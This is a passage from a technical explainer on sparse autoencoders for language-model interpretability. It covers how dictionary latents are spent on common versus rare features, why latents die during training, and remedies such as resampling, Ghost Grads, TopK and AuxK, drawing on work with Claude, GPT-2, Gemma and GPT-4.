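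As a rough calculation, if β is 0.05 and the common feature already has 97 million latents, one more latent lowers the common feature's contribution to the loss by about 2 parts in 10 billion. The first latent for a rare feature removes that feature's whole contribution, but this reduces the loss by less if the feature is more than about 5 billion times rarer than the common one. With α at 0.5, features become that rare at about rank 2.9 million. Without the multi-dimensional feature, the same dictionary would have reached rank 100 million, where features are about 190 times rarer than at rank 3 million.

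### Whether real features allow it

Michaud and colleagues then tested how many latents SAEs would use when trained on different artificial shapes. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength, the loss fell gradually. On higher-dimensional spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss reaching a plateau, and β was roughly 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions.

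When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling once there were about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU, an activation rule that gives each latent its own learned threshold. Earlier work had found features in real models that vary in strength like this, so Michaud and colleagues consider the result probably the strongest argument that tiling isn't a problem in practice.

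The difference probably arises because a latent can respond equally to a strong signal in a nearby direction and a weaker signal in its own. If the signal lies on a circle and has strength 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction. At strength 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it never fires. Narrow tiles therefore work only when the strength is nearly constant.

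*Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a follow-up from Goodfire, where Michaud and colleagues did their work, also used artificial shapes, including spheres, donuts and Möbius strips. SAEs represented these shapes in three ways, one of which was to give every point its own latent. Which of these occurred depended on how many directions the SAE used to reconstruct a point.

Real dictionaries show some signs of tiling, but not on a large scale. If thousands of latents covered a feature with only a few dimensions, many of their decoder directions would be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for almost identical directions in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 and found few. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with another latent, where 1 means the same direction.

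In the dictionary of about 262,000 latents that they examined more closely, each of these neighbours was dead over more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that still worked fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to tile a feature and then shut down latents that came too close together. In Inception-v1, an image model, they found a meaningful share of near-identical directions, though these may be duplicates. The check would also miss tiling of a high-dimensional feature, where thousands of directions can stay far apart.

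The value of α is also unclear. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma dictionaries by firing frequency and measured how steeply it fell between rank 100 and rank 10,000. The slopes were −0.74 with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 with about 32,000. They interpreted these as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so the slopes would give α values of −0.26 and −0.43, respectively. If so, α would be below any positive β, and the dictionaries would not be in the harmful case.

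That conclusion isn't safe either, because tiling would itself flatten the curve by replacing one common latent with many rarer ones. Another estimate of α comes from how quickly language models improve as they gain parameters. If their improvement reflects the frequencies of the features they learn, α could be from 0.07 to 0.34. With β at 0.05, ten times as many latents would then find between six and almost ten times as many features. Michaud and colleagues call this estimate highly speculative and leave open whether real SAEs lose many features to tiling.

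### Comparing the model with the Claude threshold

Michaud and colleagues note that learning features in order of frequency agrees with the Claude study. Their formulas also allow a closer comparison, which they don't make. If every feature takes one latent, the rarest feature in a dictionary of N working latents is the Nth most common, so its frequency is proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the Claude dictionaries, the frequency threshold fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, which matches the formula only if α is close to 0.

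With tiling, the rarest feature has a rank proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. Raising this to the power −(1 + α) gives its frequency, $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. The α cancels out, and a small β gives a threshold close to 1/N. The last column of the table applies each version to the increase from 1.03 million to 11.7 million alive latents.

| Version of the model | Features found | Threshold proportional to | Fall in threshold |
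|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature, α = 0 | N | 1/N | 11 times |
| One latent per feature, α = 0.5 | N | N^−1.5 | 38 times |
| Tiling, α = 0.5, β = 0.05 | N^0.7, up to a constant | N^−1.05 | 13 times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Unknown | roughly 1/N | about 11 times |

The approximately overlapping curves of three dictionaries are probably enough to rule out a 38-fold fall, but not to distinguish 11 from 13. The Claude threshold is therefore compatible with two very different dictionaries. In one, nearly every alive latent represents a different feature, and the features follow Zipf's law. In the other, common features take up most of the latents.

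The model doesn't explain why the threshold frequency was so close to 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. If the latents in the largest dictionary followed Zipf's law and their L0 was close to its limit of 300, the rarest would fire on about 18/N of tokens. But the Claude study counted names rather than firings, so the near-match to 1/N could be a coincidence of the counting method.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

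The Claude dictionaries contain examples of both uses for extra latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two more specific ones in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had already seen in their one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of latents for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

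The number of alive latents rose about 11-fold between the smallest dictionary and the largest, so San Francisco's share stayed almost constant. The model predicts a constant share for common features when β is smaller than α. But this is one example, which the researchers picked to illustrate splitting. Splitting wastes latents only if it cuts a single feature into pieces, and the eleven latents may instead represent things that Sonnet itself distinguishes. If so, they are rare features that the smaller dictionaries missed.

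A reader of Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), an early report on the GPT-2 experiments that Leask and colleagues later published in full, suggested testing this with the days of the week. A small dictionary might have one latent for all seven days. A larger one might have three latents that span the plane in which the days form a circle, and an even larger one might have seven. If the number stayed at seven as the dictionary grew further, the splitting would have stopped at the distinctions the model makes.

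The GPT-2 experiments added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 and measured how many of the larger dictionary's latents were new and how many refined existing ones. Leask and colleagues called a latent novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary. They chose this cutoff after seeing which latents lowered the error. The counts come from the earlier post.

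| Latents in the larger dictionary | Total | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, so random differences between training runs can't explain this many novel latents.

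These counts suggest that splitting used relatively few of the added latents. If the larger dictionary kept everything in the smaller one, 879 of its latents cover what 768 covered before. Of the 768 extra latents, 111 therefore went to finer versions of old ones and 657 to something new. That is a much smaller share for splitting than in the simulation where 97% of latents went to a single feature. But these dictionaries are tiny, and tiling takes a growing share as a dictionary gets larger, so the result doesn't show what happens with millions of latents. Leask and colleagues found a similar split between novel and similar latents in Gemma 2, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 32,000 latents, but had to lower the cutoff to 0.4.

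Larger dictionaries can also use latents for combinations of features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent all nine coloured shapes with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary may have one latent for each of the nine combinations, so that only one has to fire, which lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any information.

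If "blue" and "square" each have strength 2, their directions are at right angles and λ is 0.1, then by the formula for a single latent, adding a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.115 each time a blue square appears. The first latent for a missing feature of the same strength lowers the loss by 3.80 each time that feature appears, about 33 times as much. A latent for a combination that appears once in 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the average loss about as much as a latent for a missing feature that appears once in 33,000. Common combinations could take latents from rare features even if every feature is a single direction, whereas the tiling of a circle requires a multi-dimensional feature.

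Some real latents look like combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and many latents may therefore also contain something specific to their concept.

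The full set of GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, each twice the size of the one before, and all trained on 300 million tokens. The first doubling reduced the reconstruction error by 18% and the last by 6%. L0 changed little after the first few doublings. The smaller gains are consistent with more latents going to refinements and combinations, but rarer features would also bring smaller gains, and 300 million tokens may have been too few for the largest dictionaries.

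Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting the novel latents from several sizes and leaving out any that resembled those already collected. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304, which suggests that many latents in the ordinary dictionary add little information. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the collected dictionaries let many more latents fire at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, while an ordinary dictionary of 12,288 had an L0 of about 44. Training the ordinary dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have lowered its error by letting more latents fire.

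## A one-layer transformer: dead latents and resampling

In real dictionaries, many latents stop firing partway through training and never start again, but the allocation model assumes that every latent is available. Bricken and colleagues encountered these dead latents in 2023, when they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their one-layer model. They restarted dead latents during training, aiming each one at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. This could help rare features, since a feature without a latent worsens the reconstruction wherever it appears.

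### Why a silent latent gets no training

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed by a tiny amount. For the encoder weights of latent i, the gradient on one token is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} \times \text{ReLU}'(z_i) \times x, \qquad z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

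Here $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU. The first factor is how much the loss changes with the latent's firing strength. The second is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when $z_i$ is positive and 0 when it is negative.

On a token where the latent doesn't fire, the slope is zero, so the product is zero. The gradient for the latent's bias includes the same slope, so it is zero too. The gradient for its decoder direction is proportional to the firing strength, so it is also zero. If the latent fires on no token in the training data, its weights never change.

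This happens even when the latent would be useful. Suppose the metals latent in the earlier "copper" example had a bias of −2.5 instead of −0.1. Its pre-activation on "copper" would be 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the loss would be 4.31, the same as without the latent. Raising the bias by 1 would cut the loss to 2.61. But raising it by 0.001 would change nothing, and the gradient reflects only the effect of very small changes, so it is zero.

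The 2023 design leaves dead latents one way to recover, because it subtracts the decoder's bias vector from each activation before encoding it. Working latents continue to influence that vector during training, and any change in it shifts the pre-activations of all latents, including dead ones. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) tested this on artificial activations in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Latents whose pre-activations were always negative recovered slowly when the vector could change, and never when the researchers froze it. The Claude dictionaries don't subtract the vector before encoding, so their dead latents can't recover this way.

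### How latents fall silent

While a latent still fires, the two parts of the loss pull it in opposite directions. If its decoder direction $d_i$ has length 1, the effect of its firing strength on the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Training therefore strengthens the latent on a token only if the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, has a component greater than λ/2 along the latent's direction. Otherwise, the sparsity penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, and training weakens the latent.

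Decoder directions start out random, and a random direction in 512 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any particular residual. If the residual has length 1, its projection onto such a direction is typically about 0.04 in size and is negative half the time. With λ at 0.1, the latent needs a projection above 0.05 to be useful, which happens about one time in eight. Each firing turns the decoder direction slightly toward the residual, so the latent may become useful before the penalty stops it from firing.

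A latent also dies more slowly as it fires less often, because its weights change only when it fires. Bricken and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 activation vectors, so a latent that fires on one token in 10 million fires about once every 1,200 batches. A useless latent can therefore keep firing at a very low frequency for the rest of training.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the one-layer transformer had more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batch size was too small, the data was repetitive or training ran for too many steps, among other factors. Some of the extra steps only killed latents that were already nearly dead, even though longer training is an obvious remedy for slow learning.

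### The firing frequencies of 2023

Bricken and colleagues plotted how many latents fired at each frequency, using a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two peaks. In their example dictionary, the peaks are at about 10⁻⁵, or one token in 100,000, and about 10⁻⁷. They called the latents around the lower peak the "ultralow density cluster". They judged informally that almost none of these latents were interpretable, while almost all of those around the higher peak were. They concluded that the cluster was probably an artifact of SAE training rather than a set of rare features in the model.

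In small experiments, a gap in firing frequency often separated the groups. In dictionaries with many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the groups' frequencies overlapped, but the researchers could still separate them by also using each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder weights with its decoder direction.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, and his comment appears with the paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder weights of these rare latents were nearly identical, although their decoder directions were not. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. The same encoder direction appeared when training began from different random starting points. When Nanda trained an SAE to avoid that direction, another group of very rare latents formed around a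 new one.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. They think these latents never found a useful decoder direction. Each time one fired, training weakened it, and its weights shrank toward zero on all but a few of the model's neurons. Those few are only weakly active throughout the data. After the SAE subtracts its fixed vector, they provide an almost constant input, and a weight on a constant input works like a bias. Training could therefore push every failing latent further below zero through these weights, which would explain why the encoders look alike.

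If this is right, most latents in the lower group were dying, and their low frequencies are little evidence about rare features in the model. There was separate evidence that the model had more rare features. As the dictionaries grew, the researchers kept finding more features, including rarer ones, so they doubted that they had found them all, even in a one-layer model.

The lower peak, at 10⁻⁷, is close to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is one divided by the number of alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary. The models and dictionaries are very different, so the peak might be elsewhere for Claude. But a useless latent and a good latent for a rare chemical element could plausibly fire equally often.

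### The resampling procedure

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents four times, all in the first tenth of a training run of one million steps. They called this resampling, and it works as follows:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the latents that haven't fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Run the SAE on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors and record its loss on each.
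3. Give each vector a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw a vector using these chances, scale it to length 1, and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights in the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average for working latents, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's records for every weight and bias that changed.

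The short encoder weights make the new latent fire weakly at first, so it doesn't disturb the rest of the SAE too much. The last step is necessary because the optimiser, Adam, uses running averages of past gradients to decide how far to move each weight, and the old averages belong to the replaced weights.

Resampling increased the number of latents in the interpretable group and lowered the loss. It also did better than restarting dead latents with ordinary random weights. However, the researchers give no rigorous comparisons, because they introduced their training changes at different times and the changes can interact. Each round of resampling caused a jump in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. Any latent that died in the last 900,000 steps stayed dead.

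The new direction comes from the whole activation vector, including the parts that other latents already reconstruct. In the copper example without a metals latent, the vector is (3.1, 1.2, 1.6). A latent resampled to point along this vector would start with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the chemistry direction, which already has a latent, and only 0.54 to the missing metals direction. If it pointed along the residual, (0.1, 1.2, 1.6), its similarity to metals would be more than 0.99. The resampled latent can still turn toward metals during training, but at first it also fires on ordinary chemistry text.

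### The odds of landing on a rare feature

Suppose a feature without a latent appears on a share p of tokens and multiplies the loss on each of them by r, while every other token has the same loss. Since the chance of selection goes with the square of the loss, a dead latent lands on a token with the feature with probability

$$\frac{p r^2}{1 - p + p r^2} \approx p r^2$$

If a feature appears on one token in 100,000 and doubles the loss there, each resampling draw has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of picking a token with that feature, compared with 2 in 100,000 if the loss were not squared. This approximation holds when the resulting probability is small. The procedure also draws from a limited pool, which may not contain the feature at all.

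| Feature appears on | Expected tokens in the pool | Chance the pool has none | Chance per dead latent (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 1,000 | 819 | almost 0 | 4 in 1,000 |
| One token in 100,000 | 8.2 | 0.03% | 4 in 100,000 |
| One token in 10 million | 0.08 | 92% | 4 in 10 million |

If 1,000 latents were dead in each of the four rounds, a particular one-in-100,000 feature would have about a 15% chance of being the target at least once, and a one-in-10-million feature would have less than a 0.2% chance.

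Rare features have better odds as a group. If 10,000 missing features each appear on one token in 100,000, and no two appear on the same token, together they affect 10% of tokens. If each doubles the loss, those tokens receive 31% of the draws, so about 310 of 1,000 dead latents would be assigned to one of these features. Resampling can therefore add many rare features to a dictionary and still miss nearly all of them.

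Squaring the loss helps features that are rare but strong. In the copper example, removing the metals latent raised the loss from 0.51 to 4.31, a factor of about 8.5. If other tokens had a loss of 0.51, a token with metals would be 71 times as likely to be drawn. If the metals feature appeared on one token in 100,000, the chance of drawing a metals token for each dead latent would be about 7 in 10,000.

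Resampling a latent onto a token with a rare feature doesn't guarantee that it will learn that feature, because the latent also fires on other, similar tokens. A feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 appears about once every 12 batches. Between appearances, training may weaken the latent or shift it toward something more common. Bricken and colleagues don't report how many resampled latents still responded to the subject of the token they started from.

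### Ghost gradients

Anthropic's next method, Ghost Grads, gave dead latents a gradient without restarting them. Jermyn and Templeton described it in the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. For every latent that hasn't fired for 2 million tokens, the method computes a second output in which an exponential, $e^{z_i}$, replaces the ReLU. The exponential and its slope are positive even when the pre-activation $z_i$ is negative, so the latent gets a gradient.

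The method then scales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual and measures the squared difference between the two. It rescales this difference to match the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the loss. Because the output is shorter than the residual, training tends to raise the dead latents' pre-activations. Training also turns their directions toward whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

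With Ghost Grads, Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents, often none. The SAEs were at least as good as resampled ones with the same number of working latents, but training took about twice as much compute. In very large SAEs, though, more than half the latents could easily be dead even with resampling. If exactly half are dead, a resampled dictionary of 2 million latents has 1 million working ones, and Ghost Grads could train a dictionary of 1 million latents, all working, with about the same compute.

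Even so, a dead latent would probably move first toward the missing features that account for most of the total error, which are seldom the rare ones.

In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had applied the extra Ghost Grads loss to all latents at the start of training, and found that fixing it made the main training loss worse. Ghost Grads had helped considerably on one-layer models, but early experiments showed little difference on larger ones. In the March issue of *Circuits Updates*, the team wrote that other changes and bug fixes had made several earlier improvements unnecessary.

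The April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* describes the new setup, which used neither resampling nor Ghost Grads because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The team thought the most important change was including the length of the decoder direction in the sparsity penalty. The 2023 version had fixed that length at 1. Each latent's encoder weights also started equal to its decoder direction, and the penalty rose from zero over the first 5% of training.

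The last two changes fit the explanation of how latents die. A latent whose encoder matches its decoder fires on tokens it can help reconstruct, and a delayed penalty gives it time to learn a useful direction. But the team didn't test every change separately, so it isn't clear which ones kept latents alive. They reported no problems with dictionaries of up to several million latents. Most latents in the largest dictionary still died when Templeton and colleagues used this setup on Claude 3 Sonnet.

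### Dead or merely rare

Like the test in the Claude study, the tests that resampling and Ghost Grads use can mistake a rare but working latent for a dead one. If a latent fires independently on a share p of tokens, its chance of staying silent for n tokens is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For a latent with a firing rate of 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a sample of 10 million tokens, pn is 0.85, which gives the 43% mentioned earlier. The resampling test covered 12,500 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 102 million tokens, while the Ghost Grads test covered only 2 million. The same latent can therefore be almost certain to pass the resampling test and likely to fail the Ghost Grads test.

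| Latent fires on | Silent for 2 million tokens (Ghost Grads) | Silent for 10 million (Claude dictionaries) | Silent for 102 million (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ of tokens | 14% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 84% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 90% | 36% |

A short window could harm working latents, because Ghost Grads acts on every latent it counts as dead. A working latent with a firing frequency of 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ would receive the extra gradient 84% of the time, and that gradient would pull it toward errors on tokens unrelated to its concept. It is unknown whether this damaged rare latents in practice. Resampling uses a longer window, which mostly avoids the problem at that frequency, but at 10⁻⁸ resampling would still overwrite a working latent about a third of the time.

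A long window has the opposite weakness, because the count of dead latents can leave out useless ones that fire now and then. Nearly every latent in the 2023 low-frequency group, which fired on around 10⁻⁷ of tokens, would fire at least once in 102 million tokens. Resampling would leave these latents alone even though most were useless. *SynthSAEBench* reports similar cases on artificial data, where latents that the test counted as dead still fired occasionally.

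Checking more tokens would keep good latents for rare concepts out of the count of dead latents, but it wouldn't add the useless ones. A sample would need about 54 million tokens to keep the chance of misclassifying a working latent that fires at a rate of 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per token to 1%. For a latent that represents a one-in-a-billion concept, it would need 4.6 billion. Samples may have to be larger if they contain long stretches of the same document, because a rare name often appears several times in one place. If the latent with the 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ rate fired in bursts of five, its chance of not firing for 10 million tokens would rise from 43% to 84%.

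### What has replaced resampling

Researchers now mostly try to keep latents from dying, or use an added loss to revive them. The setup in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) does both. Before training, it adjusts the encoder biases so that each latent fires on a share of tokens equal to 10,000 divided by the dictionary size. In a dictionary the size of the largest one trained on Claude, that would be about one token in 3,400, so every latent would start with plenty of gradient. The sparsity penalty then rises over all of training instead of just the first 5%.

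The same setup adds a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient even on tokens where they are inactive. The team found that this greatly helped reduce dead latents. But the penalty applies on nearly every token, regardless of content, so it can revive a latent without directing it toward a rare feature.

Another common choice is AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which used SAEs to interpret medical text search, reports that AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in a dictionary of 9,216, although results varied considerably between the three training runs.

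In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrained the SAE itself so that the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction equals 1. That dot product was one of the measurements that separated useless latents from good ones in 2023. About 20% of latents died in their standard ReLU dictionaries of around 4,000 latents, and almost none died with the constraint. They tested it on two small language models, with dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents, far below the size at which most latents died in SAEs trained on Claude.

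Simon and colleagues traced many deaths to the state of the SAE before training begins. If the average activation vector is very long compared with the variation between tokens, it dominates every pre-activation. Latents that point away from the average then start below zero on every token. They call the ratio of the two lengths γ and estimate the share of latents that start out dead in this way as

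$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. With γ at 1, almost no latents start out dead. With γ at 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, 39% do. Subtracting the average before the encoder prevents these deaths. The 2023 setup did nearly the same thing by starting its fixed vector at the geometric median of the data, but Anthropic's April 2024 setup left this out.

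This probably isn't the main reason latents die in language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Their experiments on ESM3, a protein model, do show that dead latents can reduce the number of concepts an SAE captures. A dictionary of 8,192 latents captured 73 of 187 known biological concepts without centring, while one of 2,048 captured 100 with it. Simon and colleagues don't say whether the additional concepts were rare.

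## GPT-4: TopK and the auxiliary loss for dead latents

Most latents in the largest Claude dictionary died, so it can't show how many rare concepts a dictionary of that size would cover if its latents stayed alive. A dictionary OpenAI trained on GPT-4 activations comes closer, because only 7% of its 16 million latents were dead at the end of training (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). It has about 15 million live latents, more than the Claude dictionary, which started out twice as large.

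If the Claude threshold of one over the number of alive latents applied here, this dictionary would tend to have latents for concepts that occur at least once in 15 million tokens. Gao and colleagues didn't count names, so we don't know whether it does. Their paper, first released in June 2024, explains how they kept the latents alive. They tested the main choices on smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

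### Keeping the k largest

The GPT-4 dictionary uses an activation rule called TopK, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the k largest on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the latents' encoder weights, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned vector that the decoder adds back. The L0 is k, so researchers can choose it directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

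The rule also means that only the k latents that fire on a token get a gradient from it, even if other latents have pre-activations well above zero. If k is 32 and a token contains a rare feature whose latent ranks 40th, training on that token does not adjust that latent. With ReLU, a latent with the same positive pre-activation would have fired and received a gradient.

Leaving out the 40th latent does little harm if that latent already matches its rare feature. Suppose the 32nd latent fires with strength 0.6, the rare feature has strength 0.5, and their directions are at right angles. Replacing the 32nd latent with the 40th would remove 0.25 from the squared error but add 0.36.

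Rank matters more while a latent is still learning. If the rare feature has strength 1 but its latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to it, the pre-activation is about 0.5, which is again below the cutoff of 0.6. A fully trained latent would easily make the top 32, but this one gets no gradient from the token, so it has to learn from tokens where the cutoff is lower. If a feature appears on one token in a million and its latent makes the top 32 on a tenth of those, the 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 dictionary provide 4,000 useful examples instead of 40,000.

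Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this happens in practice, though their evidence concerns the length of activation vectors, not rarity. A latent's pre-activation grows with the length of the vector, so latents that respond mainly to length can fill the top k on tokens with long vectors. They trained SAEs on the language model Qwen3-8B with a score that depends mostly on direction. The best single latent then identified labelled concepts with an average accuracy of about 81%, up from 67%, while reconstruction stayed the same. Keeping the ordinary score but evening out the gradients between long and short vectors closed less than 7% of the gap. In this case, how latents were selected mattered much more than how heavily each token counted in training.

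The GPT-4 dictionary should avoid that particular problem, because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to length 1 first.

### What changes without the penalty

In a ReLU dictionary, the sparsity penalty excludes features weaker than λ/2 and makes latents fire too weakly. Gao and colleagues tested for weak firing by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusting the firing strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU dictionaries but not in TopK dictionaries.

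With TopK, the cutoff for weak features varies from token to token. If a latent with strength a replaces the kth latent, which has strength t, the squared error falls by a² − t², again assuming right angles. A feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.16 on a token where t is 0.3, but has no effect where t is 0.6 because its latent doesn't fire. As with ReLU, the best dictionary wouldn't omit a feature just because it is rare. TopK puts features at a disadvantage when they are weak and tend to appear alongside many stronger ones. A rare technical term in a dense paragraph could well be one of them.

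Removing the penalty also removes one reason latents die. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions, a random latent outweighed the penalty only about one time in eight. Without a penalty, it only needs to point slightly toward the residual, which happens about half the time. But a latent fires only if it is among the k largest, so it can still die if other latents grow stronger and displace it on every token.

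TopK removes many weak firings, which may also help rare latents, because a few mistaken firings can cancel out everything a rare latent contributes. Gao and colleagues generated simple text patterns to describe what each latent responds to. The share of firings that these patterns covered was over 1.5 times as large in TopK dictionaries as in ReLU ones, though precision was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer mistaken firings.

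### The auxiliary loss

To revive dead latents, Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which they describe as similar to Ghost Grads. The main reconstruction leaves a residual, $e = x - \hat{x}$. On each token, AuxK takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations and runs them through the decoder to produce $\hat{e}$, an estimate of the residual. The full loss is

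$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The usual settings are as follows:

- A latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens.
- $k_{\text{aux}}$ is a power of two near half the length of the activation vector, which gives 512 for GPT-2 small.
- The weight α is 1/32.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training, whereas Ghost Grads roughly doubled it.

Because AuxK ranks only dead latents, most of them receive gradients fairly often. If 1.8 million latents are dead and AuxK activates 512 of them on each token, the average dead latent gets a gradient about once every 3,500 tokens. But a latent that ranks 40th, below the TopK cutoff, whenever its rare feature appears isn't dead if it occasionally fires on something else, so AuxK gives it no gradient.

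Unlike 2023 resampling, AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, so in the copper example it would move them toward the missing metals feature from the start.

The other measure against dead latents is tied initialisation, which Anthropic's April 2024 setup also used. Each latent's encoder and decoder weights start in the same random direction, and training can then change them independently.

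### How many latents stay alive

Without AuxK or tied initialisation, up to 90% of latents died in a dictionary of 2 million for GPT-2 small, with k at 32. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the two together. The 90% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7% comes from a different model and a dictionary eight times as large.

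The ReLU dictionaries that the team trained for comparison had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer, so TopK itself doesn't explain the low number. The ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 used resampling, and those for GPT-4 used some of the changes from Anthropic's April 2024 setup.

More recently, Naihin and Stambler switched off AuxK in SAEs trained on 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, at three layers of each model. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that shares its budget across tokens.

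| Dictionary | AuxK | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 2 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | Off, and no tied initialisation | up to 90% |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | On | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, three layers (Naihin and Stambler) | Off | 54–69% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16,384 latents, three layers (Naihin and Stambler) | Off | 61–83% |
| Qwen3-8B, 65,536 latents (Naihin and Stambler) | On | about 0% |

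Their standard recipe includes tied initialisation, so tied initialisation alone probably isn't enough on these models. But 50 million tokens is a short run, and some of these latents might have recovered later, as latents did in the GPT-2 experiments. The dictionary with AuxK on also trained on ten times as many tokens. With the score based mostly on direction, almost no latents died on Gemma even without AuxK, and between 28% and 72% died on Qwen. The length of the activation vectors therefore seems to cause many of the deaths in these models.

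The value of k also affects how quickly AuxK revives dead latents. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trained TopK dictionaries on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and k from 16 to 256. It used a $k_{\text{aux}}$ of 512 and the same α as Gao and colleagues. Dictionaries with a small k took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially if they had many latents, and some never revived them all.

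The likely reason is that AuxK can train a dead latent but can't put it in the ordinary top k. A latent counts as alive only if it makes the top k on some token, which is harder when k is small. But a small k usually makes latents easier to interpret, so there is a trade-off between interpretability and keeping latents alive for rare features. A small k also seems to reduce the benefit of a wider dictionary. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results, doubling the number of latents cuts the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by about 11% when k is 32 and about 14% when k is 128.

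### Looking for known features

Gao and colleagues also tested for 61 features that they expected a good dictionary to represent, because a dictionary with low error and few dead latents can still miss particular features. The 61 included the sentiment of product reviews, nine European languages, people's occupations, and phrases such as "blood pressure" and "second derivative". For each feature, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent's pre-activation and recorded the best result.

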